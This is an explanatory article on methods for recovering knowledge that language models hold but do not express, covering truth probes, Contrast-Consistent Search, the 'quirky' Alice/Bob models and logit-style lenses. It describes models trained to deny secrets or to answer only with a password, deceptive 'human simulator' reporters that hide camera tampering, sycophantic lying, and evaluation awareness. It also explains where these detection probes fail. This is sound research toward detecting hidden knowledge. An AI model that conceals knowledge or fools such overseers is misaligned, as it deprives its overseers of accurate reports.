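# Probing what neural networks have learned when their usual outputs are suppressed

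## What it means to know something without showing it

Latent knowledge is information that a system has acquired and could use, but which its ordinary behaviour does not show. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) built a clear example in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*. They fine-tuned a language model (trained it further, on a small dataset) to answer every question as if a woman had asked it, but to deny knowing the user's gender. For example, it was trained to recommend 18 mg of iron a day, where the male version of the training data had 8 mg. When a user asked outright, the model replied, "I have no information about your gender". Someone who read only that reply would conclude that the model had never learned the fact, though someone who read its health advice might well conclude that it had.

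In this field, a system "knows" something if it has acquired information that can affect its behaviour. This definition leaves open whether a language model believes or is aware of anything. The system must have acquired the information before the test, because an answer it picks up during the test is not something it already knew. The information must also be able to affect behaviour, because otherwise the system could not use it. Much of the argument over particular experiments is about whether one of these conditions holds.

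Psychologists have long made the same distinction in animals, between learning, which is what an animal has acquired, and performance, which is what it expresses under given test conditions. In the classic case, called latent learning, Edward Tolman's rats explored a maze without food, then ran it efficiently once food appeared. As *Slow or sudden* (Moore and Kuchibhotla, 2022) puts it, "what you know can be very different from what you show". One of its examples is infants, who tend not to reach for a hidden object until they are about eight months old. Jean Piaget inferred that younger infants do not know that hidden things continue to exist. Later experimenters measured looking instead. Five-month-olds looked longer when a screen lifted and the object behind it had vanished, which suggests that they had expected it to be there and that reaching was the wrong thing to measure. But looking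 is also performance, and experiments on infants or rats can only infer learning from behaviour or from a recording that stands in for it.

### What happens inside a language model

With a neural network, researchers can at least open the system up and read every number in it. Most of the networks in question are transformers, the architecture behind current chat assistants. A transformer works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a long list of numbers, a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on network internals, describe what happens at each token position as a running sum:

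vector after a layer = vector before it + output of attention + output of the MLP

Attention brings in information from other positions in the text. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms what is already at the current position and often supplies facts that the network learned in training. Each layer adds its output to a running vector called the residual stream. Because layers only add to this vector, information from an early layer can persist to the end even if no later layer uses it.

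After the last layer, the final read-out turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities. The software draws one token according to those probabilities, a step called sampling, then appends the token to the text and runs the network again.

A network's weights are the numbers that training sets, and they stay the same from one conversation to the next. Its activations, which include the residual stream, are the numbers it computes while processing a particular input. A fact can therefore be in the weights but missing from the activations on a given run. Cywiński and colleagues found that their models could decline to answer a direct question without using the secret, so on many runs the activations contained little trace of it.

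Even without any suppression, the output is a narrow view of all this. The read-out compresses a rich vector into one choice of token, and earlier work reviewed in *What do your logits know?* (2026) found information in the residual stream that goes beyond the next-token predictions. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, tried to measure the gap for simple facts, and had to define knowledge exactly in order to do it. Take a question, a set of correct answers and a set of plausible wrong ones, and form every pair of one correct and one wrong answer. Take also some rule that uses the model to give each answer a score. Then

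knowledge = pairs in which the correct answer scores higher ÷ all pairs

If a question has one correct answer and four wrong ones, a rule that ranks the correct answer above three of the wrong ones scores 0.75, the fraction of wrong answers ranked below the correct one. A rule is external if it uses only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, and internal if it may also use the model's activations. The model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts when some internal rule scores clearly higher, on average, than every external rule.

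The internal rule was a linear classifier trained on the activations of three open models and tested on about 1,700 questions. It beat the external rules by a relative 40% on average, with a gap of 14% for Llama and 57% for Gemma. In 9% of the questions, it ranked the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. Nobody had trained these models to hide anything. The comparison covered only three external rules, not every possible one, so a better way of asking might close part of the gap.

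Fine-tuning can widen the gap between what a model's weights encode and what it outputs. It adjusts the weights to make the desired replies probable, but nothing in that objective requires removing the fact itself. A model that apologizes whenever a question looks a certain way satisfies the training as well as a model that has lost the answer. Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, found that models trained to withhold what they could detect often began to report it again after further training, even on unrelated material. This would be odd if the first training had erased the ability.

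### Where the block lies

"Suppressed output" covers several arrangements that have little in common except that the network's usual output is missing. They differ in where the output is blocked, which also largely determines what it would take to get around the block.

What blocks a system from showing its knowledge can lie outside the system. A rat in a maze with no food has no incentive to hurry to the far end, so an observer watching it wander can infer little about what it has learned. Too strong an incentive may have a similar effect. Moore and Kuchibhotla note that very thirsty animals tend to respond to the wrong signal early in a session, for reasons unrelated to whether they can tell the signals apart. For a language model, the closest equivalent to an external block is an instruction in the prompt not to mention something. *Seamless Deception* (2026), a study of how language models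 conceal knowledge, includes this among its methods. Deleting the instruction removes the block, because the instruction never changed the model's weights.

Trained denial and trained refusal are encoded in a model's weights. Examples include the model that denied knowing the user's gender and the publicly released models examined in *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), which censor politically or otherwise sensitive topics. Such training may have a fairly narrow effect. That paper suggests that developers probably shaped refusals on the assistant's side of the conversation in particular, so it also tests what the model writes when it continues the user's side.

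A password can control whether a model reveals what it knows. *Seamless Deception* explains how to set this up with an algorithm meant to delete knowledge. The trainer assembles one set of prompts that the model should stop answering, such as "Who is Einstein?", and another set on which its behaviour should stay the same. The second set includes a copy of each forbidden question with the password in front of it. Training then pushes the model to keep the answer but give it only when the password is present.

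Unlearning is the same procedure without the password, and is meant to remove the knowledge. Whether it succeeds is an open question in each case. An unlearned model and a locked model can give identical non-answers to "Who is Einstein?", so the non-answers alone can't distinguish them. Failure to recover the answer is also hard to interpret. Finke and colleagues point out that if the ability is gone, a failed attempt is weak evidence about the recovery method.

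Finally, a subject may know something but be unable to make the response that would show it. The infants who could not yet reach are an example, and experimenters have also deliberately blocked animals' responses. Similarly, an engineer can prevent a network from sampling certain tokens, which leaves the computation up to that point unchanged.

### Three ways of looking behind it

Researchers can decode a network's internal activations. The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict some property from activations, such as whether a statement is true or whether the user is a woman. Other tools turn activations into words. The counterpart in animals is to record from the brain.

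Researchers can instead change the question. A model that denies having a secret may still complete the sentence "My secret is:" if the researcher writes those words at the start of its reply, which is called a prefill. Measuring how long the infants looked served a similar purpose.

Researchers can also change the system, by fine-tuning it again or adding random noise to its activations, and see whether the missing answer comes back. The line between changing the system and changing the question is not perfectly sharp, since putting food in Tolman's maze changed the rat's situation more than it changed the rat. Black-box methods need only a system's inputs and outputs, while white-box methods also use its internals.

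### Three doubts about a positive result

When one of these methods produces the answer, the model may have learned it from the test. If a researcher fine-tunes a model that gives no answers on fifty chemistry questions and it then answers a fifty-first, it may have known that answer all along. But if the fifty training examples included the answer to the fifty-first question, the experiment shows only that the model can learn. Gekhman and colleagues guard against this in their definition, which requires that a scoring rule with trained parameters not have been fitted on the fact being tested. Prompts need the same care, since a leading question can give away the answer.

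A trained decoder may also supply the answer itself. A probe that labels "table" as a noun may be reading grammar from the activations, or it may have recognised the word and memorised its usual label. To test how much a probe can memorise, Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 labels at random, so that a probe could do well only by identifying the word and memorising its label. On the activations of ELMo, an older language model, a probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% on real parts of speech and 92.8% on the random labels. A linear probe scored 97.2% and 71.2%. The larger probe did only 0.1 points better on the real task but more than 20 points better on the random one, which is a strong argument for small probes, although even the linear probe memorised many of the labels. Barez and colleagues report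 that a decoder that writes sentences may reconstruct the original prompt from the activations and work out a plausible explanation from that, and that recent studies found such failures to be severe and common.

The last worry is that **the information is present but unused**. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), on models that control robots from camera images and spoken or written commands, gives the example of a robot told to pick up a red mug. A probe may read the mug's height accurately from the activations while something else guides the arm. Researchers can test this by writing a false height into the activations and seeing whether the arm goes there. They can also erase the information and check whether behaviour gets worse. Barez and colleagues warn that worse behaviour after a clean erasure means the information probably mattered, but unchanged behaviour doesn't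 show that it was unused, because the network may have had another copy.

### The phrase "eliciting latent knowledge"

The phrase "latent knowledge" comes from Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation. They imagine an AI that guards a diamond. It predicts what the security camera will show after each possible plan, and it carries out the plan whose predicted video looks best to people. Some plans tamper with the camera. To predict the resulting video, the AI must have represented the tampering, yet the video shows a safe diamond. They therefore propose training a second output, the reporter, on questions simple enough for people to answer with confidence. Two different reporters would pass that training equally well. A "direct translator" puts the predictor's own information into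 human terms, while a "human simulator" gives whatever answer a person would reach from watching the video. Their answers differ only where the person would be fooled. ARC described the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) still presents the problem through the same two reporters, but the phrase has also spread to cases like the one Finke and colleagues study, where an overseer suspects a model of deliberately holding back. The 2021 predictor need not be holding anything back, since its only output is a video in which the tampering does not appear.

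## Classifiers trained on a network's activations

Training a probe leaves the network's own weights fixed, and only the small classifier that reads the activations learns. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a language model distinguishes true statements from false ones. She collects a few thousand statements whose truth she knows, runs each through the model, and saves the residual stream at one layer and one token position, usually the last. Each statement is now a vector h with a label, 1 for true and 0 for false. She then fits

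p = sigmoid(w·h + b), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The vector w has one weight for each entry of h, w·h is the sum of their products, and b is a constant. The sigmoid maps the result to between 0 and 1, so p can serve as the probability that the statement is true. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of activations, and the probe measures how far along it an activation lies. Logistic regression, the usual fitting method, finds the w and b that make the known labels most probable. A cruder method, difference in means, sets w to the average activation for true statements minus the average for false ones. Either way, the researcher has to test the probe on statements not used to fit it, because a probe with thousands of weights can fit its training set by chance.

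Real activations have thousands of entries, but this example uses two to show the arithmetic. Two true training statements have activations (3, 1) and (1, 1), and two false ones have (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The means are (2, 1) and (0, 2), so their difference is w = (2, −1). Setting b = −0.5 puts the boundary, where p = 0.5, halfway between the means. Four held-out statements then score as follows.

| Held-out statement | h | w·h + b | p |
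|---|---|---|---|
| True A | (2, 1.5) | 2 | 0.88 |
| True B | (1.5, 2) | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| False C | (0, 1.5) | −2 | 0.12 |
| False D | (1.5, 1.5) | 1 | 0.73 |

With a cutoff of 0.5, the probe classifies three of the four statements correctly. But accuracy depends on the cutoff. If b were higher by 3, the probe would classify all four statements as true and its accuracy would fall to 50%, although it would still rank them in the same order. Researchers therefore often report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which depends only on the ranking. It is the share of pairs of one true and one false statement in which the true one scores higher. The probe ranks one of the four pairs here incorrectly (B and D), so the AUROC is 0.75 whatever the value of b. Guessing gives 0.5. An AUROC near 0 means that the probe separates the two groups well but with the labels reversed,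 as sometimes happens with truth probes.

A probe's high accuracy on held-out statements like those it was trained on is weak evidence that it can detect suppressed knowledge. To detect such knowledge, the probe has to work where the model's answers are wrong, even if the researcher could only train it where they were right.

### The quirky models

For this test, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, fine-tuned language models to make systematic errors if and only if the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt, and to answer correctly when the name was "Alice". They used 12 datasets of two-choice questions, covering cities, book authors, the sentiment of reviews, science, logical implication and five kinds of arithmetic. They fine-tuned eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on each dataset separately, which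 gave 96 quirky models.

Bob's errors follow rules, and many are mistakes a person might make. He takes a region's largest city to be its capital, and he accepts an author as correct if the first name is right. In addition problems, he accepts a sum whose first digit is one too high, so he counts 23 + 45 = 78 as true.

On Alice's prompts, the correct answer is also the answer the model is about to give, so a probe that fits the labels perfectly may have learned to predict either one. The two differ only on Bob's prompts, where a probe that learned to predict the correct answer will still do so, while one that learned to predict the model's upcoming output will predict Bob's mistakes.

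In the middle layers, the probes mostly kept to the truth. To put a number on this, Mallen and colleagues computed the share of the AUROC gap that a probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

All of these AUROCs measure agreement with the correct answers. The floor and ceiling both come from probes on the final layer. The floor probe learned Bob's labels on Bob's prompts, so it reproduces the untruthful output, and its AUROC averaged 0.53. The ceiling probe learned the correct labels on Alice's prompts and averaged 0.89. The best method, logistic regression on contrast pairs, recovered 89% of the gap, an AUROC of about 0.85 on prompts where the model had learned to give wrong answers. In this method, the model reads the question twice, once with each answer attached, and the probe receives both activations. Ordinary logistic regression on the end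 of the prompt recovered 81%.

A harder version came closer to the situation that motivates the work, in which people can check only the easy answers. Probes trained on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions were tested on the hardest quarter of Bob's. The best method still recovered 75% of the gap, with an AUROC of 0.79. These figures are averages, and recovery varied widely by topic. It was 92% for questions about which hemisphere a city is in and 40% for science questions. For capitals and authors, the percentage is not meaningful because fine-tuning had barely taught Bob's errors, so the floor and ceiling nearly coincided.

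The choice of layer matters a lot because early layers carry little usable signal, while probes on late layers sometimes predict the network's output instead of the correct answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore take the earliest layer whose probe achieves at least 95% of the best layer's margin above 0.5 on held-out prompts like those it was trained on. If the best layer reaches 0.90, for example, they take the first layer to reach 0.88. This rule doesn't require correct labels for Bob's prompts, which a researcher with an untrusted model wouldn't have.

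However, information about the truth survives nearly intact through the final layer. A probe trained with correct labels on Bob's own prompts reached an AUROC of about 0.862 there, compared with 0.867 for Alice's. But in the late layers, a probe trained only on Alice's prompts no longer finds this information reliably.

Mallen and colleagues also used the same probes to detect when a model may be answering untruthfully, without working out the correct answer. For each prompt, they listed the probe outputs from every layer, and they fitted a Gaussian distribution to the lists for Alice's easy questions. They then measured how far a new prompt's list lay from that distribution. With the best probes, this distance separated Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUROC of 0.95, although the detector had not been trained on any examples of untruthful behaviour.

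A single name switches the quirky models between two policies, one of them honest, so the 89% is not a reliable estimate for models that deceive without such a switch. Mallen and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a model never tracks the truth and only agrees with it where people can check. Every label a researcher can supply would then fit the wrong mechanism as well as the right one. This is the same problem as ARC's human simulator, with a probe in place of the reporter.

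### Where truth probes stop working

Since 2023, much of the work on truth probes has examined how well they generalize to material unlike their training data. Negation is a simple case. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that, from layer 4 onwards, probes trained on plain affirmative statements were almost perfect on other statements of that kind. On negated versions, the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC close to 0, meaning they consistently scored false statements as more likely to be true than true ones. A probe would behave like this if it had learned to detect something like word association, since "Paris is not in France" contains the same associated words as "Paris is in France". Probes from the middle layers generalized well to negated statements, which is another reason to prefer those layers.

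Probes can also fail when the task or the source of the data changes. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that probes for correct answers generally fail on new tasks, and that probes for different tasks rely on almost entirely different parts of the activations. For medical questions, *Investigating Linear Probe Robustness to Linguistic Register, Medical Specialty, and Corpus Shifts* (2026) found that rewording in a different register left the truth direction largely intact, but that moving to another collection of questions broke it, even when both collections were exams. Probes with only two labels also have no label for statements that are neither true nor false. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) found that such probes often gave these statements one of the two labels with high confidence.

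The results on lying bear most directly on suppressed output. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports on probes for Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than any of the quirky ones. The probes were nearly perfect within each dataset, and those trained on any one of five kinds of truth also worked well on the other four. But these probes failed to detect sycophantic lying, where the model tells users what they want to hear, and what the paper calls expectation-inverted lying. A probe trained on expectation-inverted lies scored only about 0.28 on the five ordinary kinds, while a probe trained on all the datasets together did well on all of them. So there does seem to be a direction that covers every case, but a researcher who trains on one kind of truth or lie may well miss it, which means she has to think of the kinds of lie she wants to detect in advance.

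One explanation is that context changes the truth direction. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), which studies probes trained on data where the truth and the prescribed answer coincide, reviews work describing context as rotating and rescaling this direction without removing the information. This would fit the late layers of the quirky models, where a probe trained on the right labels could still recover the truth. The same review mentions probes trained on instructed lies and tested on models fine-tuned to deceive without instruction. They separated honest from deceptive answers in one model but failed in another, whose reasoning and final answer diverged.

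### Searching without labels

All of these probes need labels, which don't exist for questions that no person can answer. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method meant to work without labels. It relies on the logical constraint that yes and no can't both be correct answers to the same question.

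For each question, CCS forms a contrast pair, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and saves the model's activations for both. The most obvious difference between the two is just the final word. To remove it, the method subtracts the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation, and does the same for "No". It then fits a linear probe that gives each text a probability of being true, p⁺ for the "Yes" version and p⁻ for the "No" version. Instead of comparing these with labels, it minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over all questions:

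consistency = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]²

confidence = [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

Suppose that p⁺ = 0.8 and p⁻ = 0.3 for the question about cats. The two probabilities should add up to 1 but add up to 1.1, so the consistency term is (0.8 − 0.7)² = 0.01. The confidence term is 0.3² = 0.09, so the loss for the pair is 0.10. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻, which gives 0.75, a "yes". The confidence term is there to prevent the probe from always outputting 0.5, which would make the consistency term zero but give a loss of 0.5² = 0.25 on every pair.

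Swapping the two probabilities, so that p⁺ = 0.3 and p⁻ = 0.8, also gives a loss of 0.10. CCS can therefore find a direction that separates the answers without determining which end of it is "true". In their evaluation, Burns and colleagues used whichever labelling was more accurate, but they also describe a way to identify the "true" end, in principle, without labels.

The experiments covered six models and ten datasets. The averages exclude T0 because it had been trained on nine of the ten. CCS had an average accuracy of 71.2%. Asking the models directly, with the cutoff adjusted so that half the answers fell on each side, gave 67.2%, and logistic regression with labels gave 83.7%. The accuracy of CCS also varied about half as much across prompt wordings as that of direct questioning. So the activations contained information about the answers that could be used without labels, at least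 in models of that period.

The evidence on suppressed output was thinner. Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, hoping that the model would imitate them. The prefix made little difference to most of the models, but UnifiedQA's direct accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS went from 82.1% to 83.8%. They add in a footnote that models behaved much the same when the answers in the prefix were correct, so the prefix may have lowered accuracy simply because it was unusual text. CCS remained accurate on activations from the encoder, the half of UnifiedQA that processes the input, but fell from 81.0% to 73.5% on those from the decoder, which generates the output. They did not test the method on models that lie. They also note that it can work only if the model actively evaluates whether the input is true, and a model that simply declines to answer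 may never do that.

### Other features that satisfy the same loss

The case for CCS rested on the claim that few features other than truth are consistent in this way. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that many are. For any yes-no property of the question itself, such as whether it mentions an animal, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 if the question has the property, and p⁺ = 0 and p⁻ = 1 if it doesn't. For a question that mentions an animal, the consistency term is [1 − (1 − 0)]² = 0 and the confidence term is min(1, 0)² = 0. Both terms are also zero for a question that doesn't. The probe therefore achieves the lowest possible loss, zero, even though its output is unrelated to which answer is correct.

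This proves that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. Farquhar and colleagues accept this, and point out that the outcome then depends on which feature is most prominent in the activations, which the loss doesn't control.

Their experiments deliberately made other features prominent. One gave Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, film reviews with the word "Banana" or "Shed" added at random to the end of each prompt. CCS and two standard methods for finding structure in unlabelled data then did no better than chance at predicting whether the review was positive. In many runs, CCS instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a less artificial version, the prompt included a sentence such as "Alice thinks it is positive", with her opinion chosen at random, and the methods learned her opinion instead of the review's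 sentiment. Another version never gave Alice's opinion of the text in question, but explained that she always gives the wrong topic for texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then predicted Alice's wrong answer for companies.

Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most and does not use consistency. The two methods gave the same answer more often than their accuracies alone would predict. Burns and colleagues had already found that a PCA variant reached 70.1% accuracy, barely below CCS. Most of CCS's accuracy therefore seems to come from the contrast pairs, and rather little from the consistency loss.

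Burns answered the general worry by arguing that a model may contain several truth-like features, but only a few, so a researcher could list them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues doubt that there would be only a few. Predicting text from the internet rewards a model for representing what political groups, cultures and famous people believe, and features for these beliefs would satisfy the same consistency conditions as the truth. This is probably the harder problem, because a better loss might exclude "Banana" but would be less likely to exclude a coherent set of false beliefs. Their Alice experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks because, as they say in a footnote, the probe may only have detected whether the two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the prompt matched.

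CCS had a mixed record on the quirky models. On Bob's hard questions, it recovered 54% of the gap, against 75% for the best method with labels. The main attraction of a method that needs no labels is that it can train on all the questions, but when CCS did so, the figure fell to 15%. In its favour, CCS rarely learned to track the model's output. When it did well on Alice's prompts, it usually did well on Bob's too, which was much less true of the supervised probes.

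Later work has tried to repair CCS. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) observes that subtracting the averages removes only the most salient difference, the final word, and leaves CCS to find the next most salient one. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (2025) recasts the search as an eigenvalue problem, which yields a set of directions and a number for each. These numbers give a rough indication of how well a dataset isolates a single feature, so a researcher might use them to detect a "Banana" in her data, but she could not use them to determine which direction represents the model's knowledge.

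### Checking whether the probe did the work

Labels bring back the doubt about the decoder, since a probe that trains on labels can learn the task by itself. The control tasks of Hewitt and Liang, which give every word a random label, turn this doubt into a measurement:

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

On the parts-of-speech task, their linear probe had a selectivity of 26.0 points, while the probe with one hidden layer had only 4.5. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 raised that probe's selectivity to 16.6 and barely lowered its accuracy on the real task. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the input and hidden layers during training, was the most popular remedy at the time, but it did not reliably improve selectivity.

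Selectivity can also change a conclusion about the network. Linear probes tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately from ELMo's first layer than from its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but selectivity was lower on the first layer (26.0 against 31.4). The first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify from it, rather than because it represents grammar better.

These results are from 2019, and critics soon objected to the design. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but it always has the same label in the control task. The task therefore tests only memorisation and is not much like language. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that only the probe can learn random labels. When probes were trained on activations from a network with random weights, accuracy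 on the control task dropped substantially, so the score depends on the network's representations as well as the probe. Selectivity is more useful for comparing probes on the same activations than as a clean measure of what a probe has memorised.

Barez and colleagues still present this control as the standard baseline, and current work adapts it to the shortcuts available to particular probes. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether a hidden state is associated with success or failure on a question. Some positions in the text have higher success rates than others, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. The control probes therefore train on labels shuffled among states at the same position, which preserves each position's success rate but randomizes which questions are labeled as successes. The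 real probes beat these controls in all 50 cases, by an average AUROC margin of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for the other.

In the equivalent check for the quirky models, Mallen and colleagues drew random directions instead of training a probe. They used Alice's easy questions only to decide which end of each direction meant "true". Even among these directions, reasonably good classifiers were fairly common. A truth probe should therefore have to outperform both random directions and chance.

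### Checking whether the network uses the information

Even a selective probe may detect information that the network computes but does not use. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues tested for this in *Amnesic Probing* (2020) by erasing the information and observing how the network's behaviour changed. They trained a linear probe for a property, removed the direction it found from every activation, trained another probe on what remained, and repeated this until no linear probe did better than always guessing the most common label.

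In the two-dimensional example, removing the direction (2, −1) moves true statement A from (2, 1.5) to (1, 2) and false statement C from (0, 1.5) to (0.6, 1.2). w·h is now 0 for both, so the probe gives them the same score. Each statement's component at right angles to that direction does not change.

They applied this to the last layer of BERT, a language model trained to fill in hidden words, and measured how often it still predicted the right word. Removing any directions might lower accuracy, so as a control they removed the same number of random ones. Before any removal, accuracy was about 94%.

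| Property | Probe accuracy | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entities | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |

Elazar and colleagues found that a probe could identify the start of a phrase well from BERT's activations, compared with 59% accuracy for always giving the more common answer. Erasing this information did not harm BERT's performance, but erasing part of speech did. Across the six properties they studied, a probe's accuracy did not predict how much harm erasing the property would do. They also count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, but the evidence for this is weaker, because erasing them meant removing 738 directions, and removing that many at random did nearly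 as much damage.

The experiment covered one layer, and BERT might have used phrase boundaries in an earlier one. The removal is also linear, so a copy in some nonlinear form would survive it. If a model suppresses a fact and never expresses it in its answer, erasing the fact can't make the answer worse, so a researcher would need to measure some behaviour in which the fact still shows. For the model that denies knowing the user's gender, this would be the health advice.

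Mallen and colleagues tried a related intervention. They flipped each activation to the other side of the probe's boundary and checked whether the quirky model's answers changed. Directions from difference in means affected the answers far more than those from logistic regression. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where difference in means carried over best to Bob's prompts. So a direction that works well for reading the truth can still have little effect on the output.

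### How the direction depends on the prompt

Every probe also depends on the prompts that produced its training activations. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) measures this dependence for evaluation awareness, meaning whether a model internally represents that it is being tested. Researchers usually look for evaluation awareness by subtracting the average activation on prompts that look like ordinary use from the average on prompts that announce a test. They then score the model by how well the resulting direction separates other test prompts from real user requests. Two earlier studies used such scores to examine whether awareness grows with model size and reached opposite conclusions.

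Noël wrote six framings that announce a test and six that suggest ordinary use, then wrapped each of the 36 possible pairs around identical task text. Across four Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, score correlated positively with model size for 21 pairs and negatively for 15. Changing only the ordinary-use wording moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Whether larger models appear more or less aware therefore depends on the wording, which a researcher who tries only one pair would not discover.

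The directions also varied. Cosine similarity is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles. Directions from the same pair of framings but different task items had a similarity of 0.9995, while those from different pairs averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. The usual check, repeating the measurement on new items, would therefore make a probe look extremely stable while missing the main source of variation. Consistent differences between models accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the scores. Noël estimates that adding more items would hardly help, and that a fair comparison between models would need about nine framings even if the models differ as much as the published scores suggest.

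He also adapted the control task to this kind of probe by randomly swapping which prompt in each training pair counted as the test. The resulting directions carry no information about evaluation, yet they reached 70% to 116% of the published scores he checked. This is partly because the prompts used for scoring are easy to tell apart. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993.

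His main figures come from four models in one family. Two other families also gave both positive and negative correlations, but the effect sizes differed. He claims only that these scores can't support comparisons between models, not that models fail to represent evaluation. One of the two earlier studies had found that awareness rises with model size. That finding held after the one correction he could apply, which lowered the correlation from 0.60 to 0.56.

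Truth probes often use the same difference in means, so they may well have the same weakness, but Noël did not test them for it. There is some evidence from the quirky models. Mallen and colleagues replaced the single prompt template with a mixture of ten or more on one of the base models, Mistral 7B. The share of the gap recovered dropped from 67% to about zero for CCS, and from 87% to 83% for logistic regression on contrast pairs.

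## Translating activations into words

A probe detects only the property it was trained to detect, so it is of little use to a researcher who doesn't know what a model is withholding. She needs a tool that can return any word, and every language model's final read-out can do this. The logit lens, which a blogger writing as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies that read-out to an earlier layer. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) used it to recover secret words that they had trained models to hint at but never say.

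The researcher takes the vector h at one layer and one token position, normalises it as the network would after its last layer, and multiplies it by the read-out matrix W, which has one row per token:

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(h))

Here norm divides h by the root mean square of its entries (real networks also rescale each entry by a learned weight). Softmax raises e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results, giving probabilities that add up to 1. The researcher then lists the tokens with the highest probabilities.

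Suppose a model has a three-word vocabulary, and its developers have trained it to apologise when a user asks for the capital of France. The rows of W are (2, 0) for "Paris", (1, 0) for "Rome" and (0, 2) for "Sorry". At a middle layer, h = (7, 1). The squares of its entries are 49 and 1, and their mean is 25. The square root of 25 is 5, so norm(h) = (1.4, 0.2) and the score for "Paris" is 2 × 1.4 = 2.8. The later layers then add (−6, 6), so the last vector is (1, 7), which normalises to (0.2, 1.4).

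| Word | Score at the middle layer | Probability | Score at the last layer | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.4 | 0.08 |
| Rome | 1.4 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 0.06 |
| Sorry | 0.4 | 0.07 | 2.8 | 0.86 |

The user sees an apology, but the lens shows "Paris" at the middle layer. The lens has no trained parts of its own, so it can't have learned the answer from a researcher's labels, which largely removes the doubt about the decoder.

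### Why early layers read badly

The logit lens decodes every layer as if it used the same coordinates as the final layer. Suppose an early layer stored (7, 1) with its entries swapped, as (1, 7), and later layers swapped them back. The lens would decode the early layer's vector as "Sorry", even though the rest of the network would treat it as "Paris". The further a layer is from the end, the more its coordinates can differ from the final layer's.

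The tuned lens corrects for this by learning a matrix A and a constant vector b for each layer and applying the read-out to Ah + b instead of h. In the example, A would swap the two entries. Training adjusts A and b until the reading matches the network's final prediction as closely as possible.

That target is a problem for anyone looking for suppressed output. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) compared several lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model made by their employer, Anthropic. One prompt required the model to identify "Mars" as an intermediate step before answering "red". The logit lens showed "Mars" and then "red" in the upper layers, but only fragments such as "vah" below about 58% of the network's depth. The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% onwards, which displaced "Mars". In roughly the first third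 of the network, the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came almost entirely from b, which is the same for every input. If a model is about to apologise, a lens this good at anticipating the output will probably show the apology rather than anything the model is suppressing.

Gurnee and colleagues propose a Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each layer, they measured how a small change in h alters the vector near the end of the network, both at the same token position and at later ones. Averaging over positions and a thousand ordinary prompts gave a matrix J, and the lens is then

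lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

If J leaves the activation unchanged, the J-lens is the same as the logit lens. Because it averages over many contexts, the J-lens shows what an activation tends to make the model say, which may differ from what the model will say in the current context. For finding suppressed knowledge, this tendency is more useful than a prediction of the current output.

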